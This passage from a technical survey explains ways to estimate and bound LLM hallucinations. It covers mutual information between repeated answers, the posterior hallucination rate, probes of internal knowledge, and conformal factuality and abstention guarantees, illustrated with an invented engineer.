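Let q(y₁, y₂) be the probability that the model answers y₁ and then, with y₁ in the prompt, y₂. The method assumes that, under the truth, one answer carries no information about the next, so the true distribution over pairs is p*(y₁) × p*(y₂). Then

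KL(q ‖ p* × p*) = I(q) + KL(q₁ ‖ p*) + KL(q₂ ‖ p*) ≥ I(q)

where q₁ and q₂ are the distributions of the two answers taken separately. I(q) is their mutual information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Divergences are never negative, so I(q) is a lower bound on the distance between the model's answers and the truth. One can calculate it without knowing the truth.

For example, a model that names Elsa or Anna with equal probability, regardless of the hint, has a mutual information of 0. A model that guesses between two cities with equal probability and then repeats whichever one is in the prompt has a mutual information of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Semantic entropy on the first question is 0.69 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them.

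The bound works in only one direction, so a model that answers "1968" regardless of the hint has zero mutual information even though it is wrong. A high value also doesn't prove ignorance. If the model takes the hint as a request for a different princess, its answers depend on each other but are all true.

Tomov and colleagues object that the method relies on unrealistic assumptions about how models respond to misleading prompts. Their impossibility proof doesn't cover the method, because the method uses more than the model's first distribution. But in their experiments the method did hardly better than semantic entropy, ranking 53% to 60% of pairs correctly on the same set of questions with several valid answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs, with groups made up of programs that behave alike.

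Mutual information can also measure disagreement between separately trained models, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) describes. The survey cites an objection by Wimmer and colleagues that mutual information then measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. For example, two models disagree completely if one always answers "Elsa" and the other always answers "Anna" to a question for which both answers are correct.

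### The posterior hallucination rate

Ignorance can also mean the uncertainty that more data would remove, which is how *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) defines it. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) builds a definition of hallucination on a similar idea, for prompts that contain worked examples. In one of its prompts, Llama-2-7B sees news snippets labelled "World", "Sports", "Business" or "Science" and must label a story about British canoeists. Six of the model's 24 answers were wrong, including "Olympics" and "Athletics". "Olympics" is wrong because the process that produced the other labels would hardly ever produce it, even though it isn't a false description of the story.

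Jesson and colleagues call this process the latent mechanism, f. For a small number ε, such as 0.05, let A(f, x) be a set of responses that contains at least 1 − ε of what f would produce for the query x. A response outside that set is a hallucination. If D stands for the examples in the prompt, and the model draws its response y given x and D, the true hallucination rate is

h*(f, x) = Pr(y ∉ A(f, x))

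Nobody observes f, so they average over every mechanism that might have produced the examples. This gives the posterior hallucination rate:

h(x) = E[h*(f, x) | D]

Suppose only two mechanisms fit the examples. One labels stories by newspaper section, so it gives "Sports" with probability 0.97 and "Olympics" with probability 0.03. The other labels them by event, with the two probabilities swapped. Given the examples, labelling by section has probability 0.8. A model that weights the two mechanisms by their probabilities answers "Sports" 78.2% of the time and "Olympics" 21.8% of the time. Its hallucination rate is 21.8% if the labels go by section and 78.2% if they go by event, so the posterior rate is 0.8 × 0.218 + 0.2 × 0.782 ≈ 33%.

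Nobody can list the mechanisms for a real task, so the estimation method has the model generate more examples and adds them to the prompt. By Doob's theorem, an infinite series of examples would determine the mechanism, so the method uses a long series as an approximation. It then generates an answer from the original prompt and checks whether that answer is unusually improbable under the extended prompt. Repeating this many times gives the estimated rate without requiring correct labels for the new queries.

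The estimate depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the examples behave like independent draws from one mechanism, so their order doesn't matter. The second is that the model's predictions match those of a correct Bayesian calculation over all the mechanisms. Jesson and colleagues cite Falck and colleagues, who found language models departing from such a calculation.

In artificial regression problems, where the experimenters knew the mechanism, the estimate followed the true rate closely but was somewhat too low, especially when the prompt contained many examples. The experimenters also compared the estimate with Llama-2-7B's actual error rate on six language tasks, setting ε to 0.75 so that only very probable responses passed. The two rates agreed well on three of the tasks, including the news labels, but diverged on the other three, where the model was barely better than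 random guessing and a warning would have been most useful.

The definition also treats the mechanism as the standard of truth. If every example in a prompt answers a question with a popular misconception, the mechanism probably produces misconceptions, and a true answer counts as a hallucination.

### What a model knows but does not output

Disagreement between answers depends only on a model's outputs, whereas some definitions classify an error by whether the model has the relevant knowledge. Adi Simhi and colleagues distinguish errors due to ignorance from errors despite knowledge. If a model reliably answers a plain question correctly but gives a wrong answer when the prompt also contains someone else's mistakes, the wrong answer is an error despite knowledge, much like the "semantic illusions" of Kim and colleagues. The distinction matters in practice because supplying a document may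 fix errors due to ignorance, but it is less obviously a remedy when the model already has the fact.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues proposed a graded definition in 2025. They take a list of correct and incorrect answers to a question and a way of scoring them, and define knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

Suppose the candidate answers for the city of Lindqvist's first job are Malmö, which is correct, and four wrong cities. If the model's output probability is higher for Malmö than for two of the wrong cities, its external knowledge is 2/4 = 0.5. If a score based on its internal activity is higher for Malmö than for all four, its internal knowledge is 1. The model has hidden knowledge whenever its internal knowledge exceeds its external knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found such gaps in three open-weight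 models.

Both approaches need the correct answers, as the scheme of Kim and colleagues does, so they can't replace an external standard of truth. Hidden knowledge also depends on the method used to read the model's internal activity.

### What a probe measures

That method is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Researchers feed the model statements that people have labelled true or false and record a list of numbers, h, from one of its layers. In its simplest form, the probe calculates

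probability of "true" = σ(w · h + b)

where the function σ turns any number into a probability, and training chooses the weights w and b to match the labels. Success shows that the activity contains information that predicts the labels. It doesn't show that the information concerns truth, or that the model uses it. If all the true statements in the training set are also widely believed, a probe that detects popularity will score just as well.

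Farquhar and colleagues found that their classifier did worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) tested 130 probe designs and reached F1 scores of up to 0.82 on one benchmark, but the probes did not generalize to other benchmarks. Training on two benchmarks in succession helped, but not consistently. Preiß also cites an argument that there are conceptual reasons why current probing techniques can't succeed.

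Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask what would justify calling an internal state a belief, and propose four conditions:

- Accuracy: the state should track the truth reasonably well.
- Coherence: the probabilities it implies should fit together, so that those for a statement and its negation add up to 1.
- Uniformity: it should work the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

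Most probe experiments test only accuracy. Marks and Tegmark provide evidence of use by shifting models' internal activity. Preiß's results are weak evidence against uniformity, since the probe could be at fault rather than the model. Bengio and colleagues build coherence into the design of their Predictor.

A state that meets all four conditions can still be wrong about a particular fact. If a model wrongly believes that Lindqvist won her medal in 1968, a perfect probe will detect that belief.

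### Consistent errors

Chen and colleagues argue that mainstream measures of uncertainty are clustering algorithms. They measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another, not whether they are correct. In the medal example, drawing more samples or grouping them better wouldn't expose the error, and other models trained on the same biography would probably also answer 1968.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this and restrict their claim accordingly. Their target is what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as a model's changing answers about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. They exclude errors that a model repeats because of bad training data or faulty reasoning, and argue that these have different causes and need different remedies. (Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" almost the other way round, for errors that persist under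 every paraphrase.)

The restriction is a fair defence of the method, but a user who sees only a low score can't tell knowledge from a consistent error.

Tomov and colleagues provide a better reason to trust low entropy, at least for questions with one right answer. Suppose a model is confident on half of all questions, meaning that it gives some answer a probability of at least 0.99. Whenever a confident answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.01, which adds at least −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 to the model's loss. If the average loss is 0.5, such errors can occur on at most 0.5/4.6 ≈ 11% of all questions, or 22% of the confident answers, so at least 78% of the confident answers are right. But calculating the average loss requires a set of questions with known answers.

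## Guarantees from labelled calibration data

A set of questions with known answers can also turn an imperfect uncertainty score into a guarantee about how often a system's outputs are correct. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method, conformal prediction, in a 2005 book. It makes no assumptions about how the model works and needs few labelled examples. However, the guarantee applies to the long run of questions, and people tend to overestimate what it implies about any single answer.

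### A guarantee from ranks

Numbers are called exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. The last of 100 exchangeable numbers is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but daily temperatures from January to June are not, because the later ones tend to be higher.

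To apply this to multiple-choice questions, we can use 99 questions with known answers and score each one 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct option. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the system outputs every option with a probability of at least 0.15 for a new question. If the four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it outputs the first two. It misses the correct option only if the new question's score is above 0.85, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

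In general, with n labelled examples and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold q is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The output then contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This is called a coverage guarantee. It holds even when the score is poor, but the system then outputs more options. If k is greater than n, no threshold works and the system has to output every option. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least 9 labelled examples, and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

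### Removing claims until the rest is safe

A chatbot can't list every acceptable paragraph, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes deleting detail from an answer instead. This protects the answer from error in much the same way as adding options to a list. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true whichever Kentucky town he was born in.

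In their method, conformal factuality, a language model splits each answer into claims, and a scoring function gives each claim c a number s(c), which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true. People then label every claim in n answers as true or false. For answer i, let

rᵢ = the highest score of any false claim in answer i

or −∞ if the answer has no false claims. Keeping only the claims that score above rᵢ would leave answer i entirely true. The threshold q is the kth smallest of these n values, and the system deletes every claim in a new answer that scores q or less. Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims that score exactly q. The stricter rule comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, and it avoids keeping a false claim whose score equals the threshold.

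The proof is short. Let r be the same quantity for the new answer. Nobody can observe r, because the new claims have no labels. But if all n + 1 answers are exchangeable, r is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so

Pr(r ≤ q) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Whenever r ≤ q, every remaining claim has a higher score than every false claim in the answer, so it must be true. The filtered answer is therefore entirely true with probability at least 1 − α. If no two of the r values are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is hardly stricter than necessary.

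Suppose people have labelled 99 biographies and α = 0.1. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. Each claim's score is the share of ten other answers from the same model that also contain it. The 90th smallest r is 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. The table applies it to five claims about Marta Lindqvist, the invented engineer.

| Claim | Score | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was an engineer | 1.0 | True | Kept |
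| Lindqvist was born in Uppsala | 0.9 | True | Kept |
| Lindqvist wrote two books | 0.7 | True | Removed |
| Lindqvist died in 1998 | 0.6 | False | Removed |
| Lindqvist's first job was in Gothenburg | 0.5 | False | Removed |

Here r is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the filter removes both errors and one true claim. If the answer had also included the wrong year for her medal, which the model gives every time, that claim would have scored 1.0 and the filter would have kept it. The guarantee allows this in up to 10% of answers. Consistent errors don't invalidate the guarantee, because the labelled biographies contain them too. If more than 10% of those biographies had a false claim with a score of 1.0, the threshold would be 1.0 and the filter would delete everything.

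### The first experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 around the start of 2024. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets and labelled every claim themselves, because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim by how often it recurred in five further answers. In the table, an answer is correct if it contains no claim they labelled false or unverifiable.

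| Dataset | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Google search questions (Natural Questions) | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

They also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of correct answers closely matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. Some of that variation is noise from testing on only 25 answers, but the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer normally has just one. With 99 independent examples and no ties, the true rate of correct answers for a threshold with a 90% target has a standard deviation of about 3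 points, so a developer who labels one set and keeps using it might well be getting 87% without knowing it.

### The cost in removed claims

Filtering can remove far more claims than it did in these experiments. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions with a 90% target. On average, only 24% of the claims remained. They then trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible, which raised the average to 39%.

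Filtering sometimes removes every claim from an answer. GPT-4's biography of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera gave his birthday, medals and personal best, but only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine remained after filtering. An answer with no claims counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of answers that aren't empty and the share of non-empty answers that are correct. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 contain a false claim. The official count treats empty answers as correct, so it gives 90%, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are correct. In tests on biographies, mathematics and search questions, they found that high targets often produced outputs with little or no content, whichever score they used. Small models trained to judge whether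 a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Long answers make the problem worse, because a single false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) account for accumulating errors with a method that ranks claims by estimated probability of truth and keeps adding them while the product of the probabilities stays above a threshold. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. The guarantee doesn't require accurate estimates or independent errors, because the method uses labelled answers to set the threshold. They report keeping substantially more claims than earlier methods.

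A weaker guarantee allows some false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tried guaranteeing only that a certain fraction of the claims is true, but gained little. For biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer, because the available scores predicted errors too weakly for a useful guarantee of no false claims.

After filtering, a language model usually rewrites the remaining claims as a paragraph, and the proof assumes that this step adds nothing. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that the rewriting can bring fabricated claims back, so it changes how the model samples its answer instead. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest a simpler precaution: showing users the list of claims as well.

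### Different kinds of question

The guarantee so far is marginal, which means it holds on average over all questions. A system can meet it while doing very badly on some of them. In a set of biographies that Cherian and colleagues used, 1.5% of the subjects had Wikipedia pages with fewer than 100 views in January 2023. Even if every filtered biography of these people contained an error, a system could reach 90% overall if 91.4% of the others had no errors.

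A conditional guarantee holds within each kind of question. Noh and colleagues obtain one by giving each group its own threshold, calculated only from labelled answers in that group:

Pr(every remaining claim is true | the question is in group g) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is the same as before, applied within each group. But the labelled data are now divided among the groups, so each threshold is based on far fewer answers. With α = 0.1 and 99 labelled answers spread evenly over 11 topics, each topic has nine answers, and its threshold is the largest of their nine r values. A topic with only eight answers has no valid threshold, so the system must delete everything.

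Cherian and colleagues fit the threshold as a weighted sum of features of the question and answer, so they don't have to divide up the data and groups can overlap. With a single threshold, the error rate on biographies varied with the subject's popularity. Their method kept the rate close to the target by removing more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual question unless it makes strong assumptions or deletes nearly everything.

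The same unevenness appears in long answers. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, set one threshold for Mistral 7B's answers about inventions and landmarks. The answers about inventions were correct more often than the target required, and those about landmarks less often. They trained a small neural network to predict the threshold each prompt needs, and divided the claim scores by that prediction. This brought both rates close to the target, though the formal guarantee is still only marginal. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also reports better reliability within subgroups when the threshold depends on features of the question.

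Cherian and colleagues save claims in another way, by letting the guaranteed probability vary. In one example, a user asks how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee would require deleting almost the entire answer, but almost all of it can stay with a 63% guarantee. The system tells the user the 63% figure, and the method ensures that the figures it reports are calibrated. Noh and colleagues object that medicine and law need a fixed, low error rate. That is a fair objection to the 63% answer, but the user at least learns how weak the guarantee is, and a nearly empty answer wouldn't have helped either.

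### Claims that depend on one another

Deleting claims one at a time works for biographies but can wreck a mathematical argument. If the filter removes the step that calculates a slope, the next step may refer to a number that the reader never sees. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, therefore use a stricter definition. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₘ is coherently factual if

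each yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the question and the accepted background knowledge

GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter then keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on, and labelled examples set the threshold as before. On the MATH problems, 90% of the filtered solutions were coherently factual, with close to 80% of the claims kept. For biographies, the graphs were nonsensical, with claims depending on each other in circles.

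*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies between claims may be unavailable in practice. The 1 − α guarantee still holds with a bad graph if people label the filtered solutions directly, and the main effect of a bad graph is then that more claims are removed. The objection does apply when the labels themselves rely on the graph, as they do in the cheaper of the paper's two labelling methods.

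Coherence doesn't guarantee a complete solution either. At α = 0.1, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer. But a correct partial solution can help the model try again, although the guarantee doesn't cover the new solution. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave filtered solutions back to GPT and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% at α = 0.05. With a filter that ignored dependencies, the error rate was 26% at the same α.

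### Abstaining from whole answers

For short answers, it makes more sense to give the whole answer or none of it. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, have the model answer several times and count how many of the other answers match the one it would give. The system answers if the count is at least λ and abstains otherwise. They choose the smallest λ for which

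(wrong answers given on the labelled questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With α = 0.1, the system may answer at most nine of the 99 labelled questions wrongly. If the new question is exchangeable with the labelled ones, the probability that the system answers it wrongly is then at most α.

In a test with Gemini Pro on questions about people's schedules, using 3,200 labelled examples and a target error rate of 10% (α = 0.1), the system gave wrong answers to 6.5% of the questions and abstained on 11.2%. When the score was the probability of the answer's text, it gave wrong answers to 8.4% and abstained on 21.9%. But a language model judged which answers were correct, and by the paper's own calculation the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. The 6.5% could therefore be as much as 11.5%, which is above the target.

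The denominator here is all questions, so a system that abstains on 80% of them and answers 10% wrongly meets the 10% target, although half of the answers it gives are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, looks instead at the share of wrong answers among those given. If the model is wrong on a fraction μ of all questions, and μ is greater than α, then any method must abstain on at least

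(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. For μ = 0.4 and α = 0.1, this is a third. Even a perfect score couldn't do better, since a system that gives all 60 correct answers out of 100 can add only six wrong ones before exceeding 10%. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong on an average of 80% of the questions in one set of Google searches, so they would have to abstain on at least 78%. Better models are the only way to lower this minimum.

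### When the questions or the model change

Exchangeability fails when new questions differ systematically from the labelled ones. Suppose users of the biography system begin asking mostly about obscure engineers, and 30% of the answers about them contain a false claim that scores above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.8, 70% of those answers are correct, and nothing in the system's output shows that accuracy has changed.

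Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another in cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target. The system missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each labelled answer also missed it in 14, at all seven adjustment speeds, though it worked much better when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor gave no false assurance, but only because it certified none of the 16 cases. It also needs the correct label for every question, and a system that had those labels would have little need for a filter.

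The model can change too. Chen and colleagues used Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 answers to set a threshold for filtering answers from small open models. Correctness sometimes fell below the target, most of all in mathematics. In another test, correctness dropped sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the calibration data restored correctness, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers.

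Even small technical changes can affect reliability. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same but changed the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, or the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, tests under the original settings substantially overstated reliability under the new ones. Developers should therefore expect to recalibrate after updating a model. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for changes of subject, and the method of Cherian and colleagues can cover changes specified in advance, but neither helps much with unexpected changes.

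### Correct according to whom

The proof does not depend on whether claims labelled "true" are true. If annotators apply the same standard throughout, the guarantee is that they would find no errors in the filtered answer. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct. For the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written some of the reference answers. For those questions, "correct with 90% probability" means a 90% probability that GPT-3.5-Turbo would label every claim in the filtered answer as supported.

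One can allow for bad labels by subtracting the share of all filtered answers that contain a falsehood annotators would miss. If that share is 5%, a 90% guarantee about labels becomes an 85% guarantee about facts. But estimating the share requires a second, more careful set of labels.

### What a user can conclude from one answer

Suppose someone asks about Lindqvist and receives "Marta Lindqvist was an engineer, born in Uppsala", with a note that the system has a 90% guarantee. If the questions and the model haven't changed since calibration, this person can conclude that, averaged over questions and calibration sets, at most 10% of the system's answers contain an error that annotators would catch.

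This biography doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being correct. Lindqvist is obscure, and the system may do much worse on obscure people. The answer also has some content, and if the system reaches 90% partly by emptying answers, those with content are less reliable than average. In the example with 60 empty answers, 75% of the rest were correct. A group guarantee for little-known engineers would be more relevant, but it would still be an average over that group.

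The user can't tell from the missing details which claims were false. Lindqvist did write two books, and the filter removed that claim only because too few of the model's other answers repeated it. The 90% guarantee also doesn't cover replies to follow-up questions unless the calibration data included questions of that kind. For example, asking about her medal may bring back the wrong year.
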